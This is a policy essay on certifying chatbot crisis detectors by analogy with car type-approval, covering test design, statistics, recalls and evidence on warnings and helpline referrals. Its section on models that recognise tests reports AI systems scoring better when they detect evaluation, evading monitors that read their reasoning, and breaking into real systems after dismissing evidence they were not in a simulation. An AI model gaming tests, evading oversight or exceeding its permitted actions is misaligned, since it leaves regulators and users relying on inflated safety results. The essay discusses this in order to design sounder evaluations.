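### What counts as the same product

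Type approval starts with defining the type. A chatbot's response to a suicidal user depends on the model's weights, the company's standing instructions to the model, any separate filters and their thresholds, and what the product remembers about the user. A regulator that treated every change to these as a new type would never finish testing. If it certified the brand name instead, the company could change all of them without new approval.

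A regulator could certify crisis detection as a single function and list the parts that affect it. The operator would compute a digital fingerprint of those parts, a short code that changes if any of the files does, and store it with each conversation. If a family complained about a conversation, the regulator could then establish which version had produced it. Changes to other parts, such as the app's colours, would not affect the certificate. Many small operators rent their model from a larger company, so the supplier would have to identify each version and give notice before replacing it.

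The certificate can also allow for planned changes. Under the AI Act, a change that the provider foresaw and documented in the first assessment doesn't count as a "substantial modification", so it needs no new assessment. The US Food and Drug Administration lets makers of AI medical devices get advance approval for a plan that sets out what they will change and how they will test it. A chatbot operator might get permission to add new slang to its detector every week, as long as detection stayed above the pass mark.

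The July version of the FRONTIER Act gives the regulator 180 days to write criteria for substantial modifications. The Act identifies frontier models by the amount of computing used to train them. That would be a poor way to tell whether a safeguard has changed, because rewriting a chatbot's instructions takes no training and could switch off its crisis response.

### Test conversations that developers have not seen

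Unlike the 14 zones of the distraction test, a chatbot's test conversations have to stay secret. This is difficult because every message to a hosted product arrives on the company's servers. Even without intending to cheat, a company that trains new models on users' conversations may also train them on the regulator's test.

The company could install a sealed copy of the product on computers that the test body controls. However, it would be reluctant to hand over its most valuable files, and the copy might behave differently from the live service. Alternatively, testers could use ordinary accounts and retire each test conversation after using it once or twice. This tests the product that users get, but the regulator has to keep paying for new conversations.

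Retired conversations are still useful for finding leaks. Suppose a detector catches 95 per cent of crises in 400 old conversations but only 88 per cent in 400 new ones of similar difficulty. Chance would very rarely produce a gap that large in samples of that size, so the regulator could reasonably suspect that the company had trained on the old set.

If a tester using an ordinary account convincingly plays a suicidal user, the operator's staff may try to call an ambulance. The test body would need a contact at the company who could stop them without alerting the engineers that a test was under way.

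### When a change needs a new test

A new underlying model, a new language or a decision to admit children should always trigger a full test. Smaller changes are harder to classify, since moving one threshold can matter more than rewriting a page of instructions. For these, the regulator can run a short test after each release and order a full one if the results get worse.

Short tests also produce false alarms. Suppose the regulator orders a full test whenever a short test's result is so poor that an unchanged detector would produce it only 5 per cent of the time. Over 52 weekly releases, an operator whose detector never got worse would have a 93 per cent chance of at least one needless full test. If the trigger were strict enough that an unchanged detector would set it off only once in 1,000 short tests, that chance would fall to 5 per cent, but the short test would need more conversations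 to catch a real decline.

The regulator should also compare each release with the version that passed the full test. If it compared each release only with the previous one and allowed a drop of one percentage point, detection could fall from 95 to 85 per cent over ten releases without any of them failing the comparison.

Urgent repairs need an exception. An operator that discovers its chatbot is giving out suicide instructions should fix it at once and have the fix tested afterwards.

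### Models that recognise a test

An AI model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, whereas Volkswagen's engineers had to write software that recognised an emissions test. The system card for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026), reports more signs that the model recognised when it was being evaluated. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Testers who search a model's reasoning for remarks such as "this looks like a test" may therefore miss some important cases.

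Suppose a chatbot responds well in 99 per cent of the conversations about suicide that it recognises as tests, and in 85 per cent of all others. If it recognises four in five test conversations, it would score 96 per cent and meet a 95 per cent pass mark, even though about one in seven real suicidal users would get a poor response. A longer test of the same kind would not help, because it would only measure the inflated figure more precisely.

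How much this happens with crisis detection is unknown, and a model may detect that it is being tested yet behave no differently. Test awareness matters most where the chatbot itself has to detect the crisis and word the reply. A separate filter that only scores text doesn't take into account who wrote it, although it can still do better on the kind of text that testers write. This is a reason to certify the separate filter first and to treat test results for the chatbot's own replies with more caution.

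Models can also mistake a real situation for a test. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, and the models discounted evidence to the contrary. A chatbot could similarly mistake a real user's message for a test or fiction, and a test that used only artificial conversations would never reveal this.

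Testers can try to reduce the risk that a chatbot recognises a test and behaves differently. They can continue real conversations, with the users' consent, instead of inventing them. If they have access to the model's internals, they can also try to suppress the signals associated with recognising a test. Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, and misbehaviour rose in some cases. Neither method is certain to work. A one-off test can show that a chatbot is able to respond well, but a certificate also needs evidence that it does so in ordinary use.

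### Repairing and withdrawing a product

A company can recall a hosted product in hours by restoring the previous version. It can also suspend the product for every user, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June 2026 after a government order. A quick update may not work, as NHTSA's long inquiry into Tesla's Autopilot recall shows, but restoring a version that has already passed the test is safer than installing a hurried repair. The operator has to pay to keep that version ready to run, and after restoring it would have to fix again any security holes closed since.

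A developer can't repair or withdraw model weights that people have already downloaded. This justifies a longer and stricter test before release wherever the harm falls on other people.

### A certification cycle for a crisis detector

In this invented certification cycle, a companion chatbot has a million conversations a month, 1,000 of which involve a user in crisis. The operator pays a fee to the regulator, which chooses the test body.

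| Step | What happens | Who holds the data |
|---|---|---|
| Application | The operator describes the detector, its languages and the planned changes | The regulator holds the description and fingerprints; the operator keeps the model |
| Full test | The test body runs 600 crisis conversations and 3,000 harmless ones | The test body holds the conversations and the clinicians' ratings; the operator sees only scores |
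| Certificate for 12 months | The regulator publishes the results by language and age group | Public register |
| Every release | The test body runs a short secret test | The test body holds the test; the regulator gets the score and the new fingerprint |
| Every three months | Clinicians check a sample of real conversations | The conversations stay on the operator's servers; only counts leave |
| Failure | The operator restores the certified version and reports the fault | The operator preserves the affected logs; the regulator holds the report |
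| Withdrawal | The regulator cancels the certificate and publishes its reasons | The test body keeps the failed results; the operator deletes the preserved logs once any appeal or lawsuit ends |

Under the illustrative limits used earlier for crisis detectors, the product must catch at least 570 of the 600 crises and wrongly flag no more than 60 of the harmless conversations. If it catches exactly 570, its true detection rate could be anywhere from about 93 to 96.5 per cent.

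The average score can hide a serious failure in one language. If the 600 crises are spread evenly over ten languages, a detector could miss half of those in Polish, catch all the others and still score 95 per cent. The certificate should therefore cover only the languages in which the detector passes separately. Sixty conversations per language are enough to expose a detector that misses half the crises, but too few to distinguish a 95 per cent detection rate from 90 per cent, so at least the larger languages should have more test conversations.

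In the sixth month, the operator installs a new model. It misses some users who reveal their distress gradually over several hundred messages, but it passes its full test because the test has too few conversations of that length. At the next quarterly check, a deliberately sensitive AI judge searches 50,000 real conversations and selects 600 for clinicians to read, either on the operator's premises or through a secure connection. At five minutes each, the reading takes 50 hours. The clinicians confirm 50 crises, of which the live detector missed 8.

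A detector that caught 95 per cent of crises would miss 8 or more out of 50 only about three times in 1,000, so the regulator has good grounds to act. The true rate may be lower than the 84 per cent in the sample, because nobody has counted the crises that both the detector and the judge missed.

The operator restores the old model the same day, and the regulator adds long conversations to the test. If detection has fallen from 95 to 84 per cent, the fault causes 110 extra misses a month. With quarterly checks, it would last six weeks on average and cause about 165 extra misses. With only a yearly audit, as in Schiff's bill, it would last six months on average and cause about 660.

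If the operator can't fix the fault or refuses to restore the old model, the regulator withdraws the certificate. Shutting the chatbot down overnight could harm people who depend on it, so the regulator could instead close it to new users and children, require a helpline notice in every conversation and give existing users a few weeks' warning. If the fault were in a weapons filter, the regulator should suspend the product immediately.

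The regulator never receives users' real conversations. This protects users, but the regulator has to trust the operator to give the clinicians a random sample. The test body should therefore draw the sample itself, using its own software on the operator's servers.

### Small firms, scarce testers and frozen designs

A full test with clinicians could cost a small company more than it earns. The FRONTIER Act avoids this problem for frontier models by tying the heaviest duties to very large spending. A spending threshold makes sense for catastrophic risks, which are greatest in the most expensive models. But it would work badly for crisis detectors, because a company with five employees may run a companion app that has hundreds of thousands of lonely users and a detector that only looks for keywords.

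A better reply comes from the car industry, where authorities also approve individual components, such as lamps and tyres. A small operator could buy a detector that its supplier had already certified, and the test body would only have to check that the operator had connected it properly and left the threshold unchanged. The regulator could also scale its fee to the number of users.

The shortage of testers is harder to solve. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that a required check before release is only as strong as CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, is able to keep up with new models. It suggests that the government could test the roughly five frontier laboratories itself, which might be faster and more independent than building a private industry. The workload looks manageable, since four teams would be enough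 if each laboratory released a major model every two months and a team needed six weeks to test one.

Four teams could not also check hundreds of companion chatbots, so a crisis-detection rule would probably need private testing organizations. The Federation of American Scientists proposes a clearinghouse to accredit and fund assessors, which would reduce their dependence on the companies they assess. The FRONTIER Act would have congressional auditors report every year on whether verifiers were still independent of the industry. Lawmakers could phase in the duty, starting with the largest chatbots and the languages with enough available clinicians. If lawmakers require every company to comply by one date before the testers exist, regulators will be under pressure to accept superficial tests.

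Certification can also discourage improvements, because an operator with a better detector might hold it back for months to avoid paying for another test. Andrew Freedman, who runs the independent-verification advocacy group Fathom, objects that writing perfect rules and "freezing them in place won't work" (Capitol Releases). He wants a competitive market of verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes.

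He is right about frozen rules, but competition alone could weaken the checks, as it may among Europe's technical services. Verifiers would need to face a penalty, such as losing their licence or paying part of the compensation, when a product they had passed later failed. Planned changes and short tests deal with delay more directly. An operator could release a better detector the same week if it passed the short test, and would pay for a full test only after a major change or when the certificate expired.

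## Whether required warnings change what happens

Approval tests show whether a safeguard can detect a drowsy driver or a suicidal user. A safeguard can pass its test and still prevent no harm, because the person may not respond to it or the response may not help. Showing that a safeguard works therefore also requires separate evidence that people respond and that their responses prevent harm.

| Claim | Supporting evidence in cars | Supporting evidence in chatbots |
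|---|---|---|
| The system detects the state | Warnings match the driver's real condition | Flags match clinicians' judgement |
| The person responds | Drivers look up sooner or stop for a rest | Users contact a helpline or a friend |
| Harm falls | Fewer crashes than in similar cars without the warning | Fewer suicide attempts than among similar users without the safeguard |

If a system detects 40 per cent of drowsy drivers and half of those drivers stop to rest, it gets only 20 per cent of drowsy drivers off the road.

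### Insurance claims from Mazda cars

In *2015–23 Mazda advanced driver assistance systems* (2025), the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), an American nonprofit that analyses insurance data, tests whether a drowsiness warning reduces insurance claims. The study covers 11.3 million vehicle years, each equal to one car insured for one year. Mazda offered many of its assistance systems only in bundles, so HLDI compared cars with each bundle to cars with none, adjusting for differences such as the model, the state and the driver's age.

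The table leaves out one intermediate bundle. Collision claims pay for damage to the insured driver's own car.

| Systems in the car | Share of insured time | Change in collision claims (95% interval) | Change in claims for damage to others' property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front automatic braking with collision warning | 13% | −2.6% (−3.7 to −1.5) | −13% |
| The same, plus adaptive cruise control, lane-keeping and automatic high beams | 5% | −5.5% (−7.1 to −3.8) | −19% |
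| The same, with newer braking that also detects pedestrians | 32% | −16.2% (−24.7 to −6.8) | −30% |
| The same, plus Driver Attention Alert | 5% | −13.2% (−22.7 to −2.5) | −23% |
| The same, plus rear automatic braking | 2% | −17.3% (−26.0 to −7.6) | −39% |

Insurance claims fell clearly in cars with automatic braking. IIHS's *Safety benefits stack up from driver assistance features* (2026) attributes the most noticeable extra gains to newer automatic front braking and to automatic rear braking. Rear braking prevents many of the parking bumps that make up most claims, so a large fall in claims doesn't necessarily mean a large fall in deaths.

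Adding Driver Attention Alert brought no further reduction. The system estimates tiredness indirectly, from a road-facing camera and other vehicle data, like the systems the EU drowsiness rule was written for. It works only between 65 and 140 km/h, after about 20 minutes of driving, and may not function where lane markings are unclear. HLDI suggests these limits may explain the result.

Cars with the alert had about 4 per cent more collision claims than cars with the bundle below it, but chance could easily produce a gap of that size. The two bundles' intervals overlap widely, so the study doesn't rule out a modest benefit from the alert. The intervals are probably wide because few recent Mazdas had none of these systems. Both bundles were compared with that same small group, so comparing them directly would be more precise, but HLDI doesn't report an interval for that comparison.

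A realistic benefit would also be too small for this study to find. ADAC's *Analyse der Unfallvermeidungspotentials von In-Cabin Sensing Systemen* (2022) attributes nearly 2 per cent of severe crashes outside towns to tired drivers. If tired drivers caused the same share of collision claims, the alert detected 40 per cent of those drivers, and half of the drivers it detected stopped, claims would fall by 0.4 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that fall, researchers would need about a million claims each from cars with and without the alert. The study had only about 560,000 vehicle years of data for the bundle that added the alert.

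Researchers would need far fewer claims if they knew how each crash happened. If tired drivers cause 20 per cent of crashes in which a car drifts off a fast road, the same alert would cut those crashes by 4 per cent, and about 10,000 claims in each group would be enough to detect the difference. But HLDI's insurance data don't include the type of crash.

### Forecasts, lorry fleets and the first months of the mandate

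In 2022, ADAC forecast the benefits of cabin sensing by multiplying four figures: the share of crashes the system could address, its effectiveness, the share of cars that have it, and the share of time drivers leave it on.

| | Crashes caused mainly by distraction, tiredness or illness | Also counting crashes where distraction or tiredness contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Share of severe crashes outside towns | 10.6% | 25% |
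| Effectiveness | 75% | 75% |
| Cars with the system after 25 years | 90% | 90% |
| Time switched on | 95% | 95% |
| Crashes avoided | 7% | 16% |

These are the optimistic figures. With ADAC's lower assumptions (50 per cent effectiveness and 76 per cent of cars), the results are about 4 and 9 per cent.

ADAC had no crash data to measure how effective cabin systems are. It started with a figure of 40 per cent from an insurers' study for the effectiveness of automatic emergency braking, raised this to 50 because a cabin has fixed dimensions, and assumed that progress would raise it to 75. But automatic braking acts by itself, while ADAC acknowledges that the first cabin systems only warn the driver. ADAC also assumed a system that works in all weather and for every kind of driver, and recognises medical emergencies.

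A more cautious calculation gives a much smaller benefit. Distraction and tiredness alone account for about 7 per cent of the severe crashes. If the system detects 40 per cent of these cases and half the drivers respond in time, it would prevent about 1.2 per cent of severe crashes outside towns once 90 per cent of cars have it. That would still be worthwhile for a cheap system.

The European Commission forecasts that the safety systems in the 2019 law will together save more than 25,000 lives and prevent at least 140,000 serious injuries by 2038. That total includes automatic braking and lane-keeping, so it can't be used to judge the effect of either driver warning.

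Camera warnings have changed drivers' behaviour in commercial fleets. Michael Fitzharris and colleagues reported in 2017 that alarms in the cab cut fatigue events, such as long eye closures, by about two thirds compared with silent monitoring. When the employer also received feedback, the reduction was about 95 per cent. This is good evidence that drivers respond to warnings, but these reductions were in fatigue events rather than crashes, and private drivers have no employer receiving feedback on their driving.

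It is too early to judge the distraction mandate by crash figures. The mandate has covered all new cars for only five months. If new cars replace about 4 per cent of Europe's fleet each year, those registered since July make up less than 2 per cent of it. Even if the warning prevented 5 per cent of their crashes, total crashes would have fallen by less than 0.1 per cent.

The timetable will also make later analysis difficult, because automatic braking for pedestrians and cyclists became compulsory for cars on the same dates as the distraction warning. If new cars hit fewer pedestrians, researchers will struggle to separate the two effects, much as HLDI did with Mazda's bundles.

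### When a warning is enough

HLDI's results don't show that warnings in general are useless. Mazda's blind-spot and rear cross-traffic alerts only warn the driver, yet cars with them had 13 per cent fewer claims for injuries to other people. These alerts signal a vehicle the driver may not have seen, and the driver can respond by staying in their lane for a few more seconds.

To obey a drowsiness warning, a driver has to find somewhere to stop, rest and accept arriving late, and may already have decided to carry on despite feeling tired. A distraction warning is easier to obey, since the driver only has to look up. But it may come too late, and drivers can go straight back to what they were doing, as many did in the Tesla study.

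Monitoring may therefore be worth more when it adjusts other systems, an approach Euro NCAP now rewards. Suppose a car travelling at 50 km/h begins emergency braking 200 milliseconds earlier because its driver is looking away. It covers 2.8 metres in that time. With firm braking of 8 metres per second squared, the earlier start is enough to avoid a collision that would otherwise happen at 24 km/h, without the driver having to notice or do anything.

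This calculation covers one situation and isn't evidence from crashes. It also assumes the car has already detected the obstacle, and earlier braking can't help if the car doesn't recognise what is ahead. But drivers can't ignore the adjustment or get used to it as they can a beep, so regulators have good reason to test it in real traffic.

### Telling users that a chatbot is not human

Two large experiments have tested the kind of notice that several laws now require. In both, the notice had little or no effect on a chatbot's influence.

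In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. They randomly assigned participants to see no notice, a prominent label and banner identifying the chatbot as AI, or the same label with a description of the chatbot's persuasive aim and instructions.

| Notice | Average movement towards the chatbot's position, on a 100-point scale |
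|---|---|
| None | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 13.1 points |
| AI label, aim and instructions | 6.3 points |

The AI label probably failed because it gave people no new information. In every group, 98 or 99 per cent knew they had talked to a chatbot. But few could have known that it had been instructed to persuade them and to conceal this. The researchers chose policies on which chatbots had already proved persuasive. They also note that the effect of the fuller notice may fade as people get used to it.

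In the other experiment, reported in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that took their side. A permanent banner reading "This chatbot is AI, not human" had no detectable effect on how participants saw the chatbot, whether they thought they were in the right, or whether they intended to make amends.

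Stronger banners, which warned that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong, slightly reduced trust in it but didn't reliably change participants' views of the conflict. The intervals include a small benefit. Even so, a legislature that judged the stronger banners by asking users whether they trusted the chatbot less would wrongly conclude that the banners had worked.

Neither experiment tested the reminders that New York and California require every three hours. The participants were adults having one short conversation, not lonely teenagers who had talked to the same AI companion for months. The results also don't show that AI labels are pointless when people can't tell whether they are talking to an AI, such as on a phone call with a convincing synthetic voice.

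Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo fear that these reminders could do harm, according to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, which summarises their February 2026 opinion paper. They argue that people often confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and won't judge them, so a reminder may strengthen the attachment. It may also make isolated users feel more alone. They warn that, in the worst case, a user might think of suicide as a way to join the chatbot, a wish that one young person who died expressed in their final message.

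This argument isn't based on a trial, and the two experiments can't settle it because neither focused on distressed users. But a fixed timer does have a real weakness, because it may interrupt a conversation about suicide with a notice that the user has nobody to talk to. Laestadius wants research on when to pause reminders. In the meantime, a law could let the operator replace the reminder with a crisis referral when its detector flags the conversation.

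### Break reminders

There appears to be no published trial of break reminders in chatbots, although several American states require them. The closest evidence comes from smartphones.

*A Notification Based Nudge for Handling Excessive Smartphone Use* (2025) measured participants' phone use for a week, showed them notifications about their app use for a second week, and then stopped the notifications. Average weekly use fell from 41 hours 27 minutes to 38 hours 57 minutes, or 6 per cent, in the second week, then rose to 42 hours 27 minutes after the notifications stopped. This is weak evidence, because phone use also varies from week to week for other reasons, but it suggests that any benefit lasts only as long as the notifications do.

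Stronger measures seem to work better. *Before You Scroll Again* (Shahu et al., 2026) cites a review of digital self-control tools which found that lockouts outperform notifications but often frustrate users. It also describes a field experiment in which 280 people had to wait briefly before an app opened and could then choose not to open it. Over six weeks, they opened the apps 57 per cent less often.

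People who install such a tool presumably want to use their phones less, whereas a legally required reminder also reaches users who don't. The delay comes before a session starts, when stopping is easy, but a reminder after three hours may interrupt a conversation the user cares about. Operators could test a short pause at the start of each new session as an alternative.

### From a helpline number to a call

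*Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that helplines can reduce immediate risk, but that referrals from search engines do little to get people to use them. A chatbot that detects every suicidal user and shows each one a helpline number may therefore help only a few.

Even people who visit a helpline's own website often don't open the page about contacting it. Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline*, report that about 3,800 people a month complete a self-test for suicidal thoughts on the Dutch helpline's site. Seventy per cent score high, but fewer than 10 per cent of everyone who takes the test go on to the contact page.

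Suppose a chatbot has 1,000 users in crisis. If it detects 900 of them and 10 per cent of those contact a helpline, 90 people make contact. Raising the detection rate from 90 to 95 per cent would add 5 more, while raising the share who make contact from 10 to 20 per cent would add 90. A certificate that measures only detection gives operators no reason to increase the share who make contact.

Users' accounts help explain the low uptake. Ajmani and colleagues surveyed 53 American adults who had turned to AI in a mental health crisis. More than half had never tried a helpline, and only three said they were often or always likely to use one. About a third had turned to AI because they feared people would judge them. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 202 adults, most of whom were already receiving clinical care. The respondents' most common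 reason for using AI was not wanting to burden others.

Varadarajan and colleagues also found that the more severe people's problems were, the less they wanted the chatbot to escalate a crisis. Escalation may still help people in danger who don't want it, but the finding suggests that operators can't assume users who like a referral in a survey represent those who need it most. Both surveys included only people who had used AI for support, so they missed anyone who called a helpline instead.

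Research on referrals often does not measure whether people get help. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) counts how many times, up to ten, a user must refuse before a chatbot stops recommending outside help, but it does not measure whether anyone gets that help. *Effectiveness of Hybrid AI and Human Suicide Detection Within Digital Peer Support* reports that human moderators sent crisis resources an average of 245 seconds after their last assessment question, but it did not follow users after the referral.

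Direct studies of unsolicited messages are rare. *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures*, a review of 24 studies, found only three on messages to people identified through their online activity as being at risk of suicide. The largest had 1,403 participants. A study of that size could show whether the messages lead more people to seek help, but suicide is too rare for it to show whether they prevent deaths.

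### Requiring a safeguard before anyone has shown that it works

Legislators sometimes have good reasons to act before they have proof. Small benefits only become measurable once very many people have the safeguard, and people who choose to buy it may differ from those who don't. HLDI warns that this difference may have affected its own results. Waiting also delays the benefits if the safeguard works.

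A universal mandate can eliminate the comparison that would show whether it works. Once every new car has a distraction warning, researchers can compare new cars only with older ones, which differ in many other ways. Similarly, if the law requires every companion chatbot to show a reminder, no operator can lawfully withhold it from a random group of users.

The case for requiring a safeguard before trying it out is strongest when the safeguard is cheap and its mistakes do little harm. The car warnings roughly meet that test, because a driver can switch them off. Showing a helpline number also meets it. Calling the police doesn't, and neither does telling a distressed user that their only confidant isn't real. Legislators should ask for trials of those two measures before requiring them everywhere.

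For cars, a mandate should make manufacturers give researchers a list of the systems in each vehicle. HLDI depended on Mazda for this list because vehicle identification numbers don't show optional equipment. Legislators should also adopt the UN proposal to store warning data in crash recorders, and police should record how each crash happened. Researchers need the distances driven, too. Legislators could make the analysis much easier by introducing the warning a year before or after other major safety systems.

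The General Safety Regulation requires the European Commission to report by July 2027, and every five years after that, on what the safety systems have achieved. The first report is due only a year after the distraction warning became compulsory in all new cars. It could still cover how often the warnings sound, how often they are wrong and how many drivers switch them off, but the Commission would have to start collecting that information now.

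Chatbots are easier to evaluate because an operator can show different versions to different users at random. No suicidal user should be denied a helpline number for the sake of a trial, but an operator could compare a plain number with a button that starts a text chat, or with a number preceded by a question about what is stopping the user from calling. If 10 per cent of users contact the helpline after seeing the plain number, a trial with about 3,800 users in each group would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise to 12 per cent.

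Large operators would have enough users for the trial. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users showed explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so that was about 1.2 million people a week. Each version could have its own link to the helpline, and the helpline could count the contacts from each link without the operator learning what anyone said. An independent ethics board should approve the trial and be able to stop it if one version appears to do harm.

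A law can permit such trials by requiring a referral or reminder while letting the regulator approve variations in its wording and timing. The law should state in advance which results would lead to a change. For example, a legislature could let the duty to show break reminders expire after four years unless a trial finds that they shorten long sessions without increasing distress. Automatic expiry would be too risky for crisis referrals, because an operator could drop them if nobody had finished a study. The law should instead require the regulator to publish the evidence on crisis referrals by a fixed date and replace the standard referral if another version gets more people to seek help.
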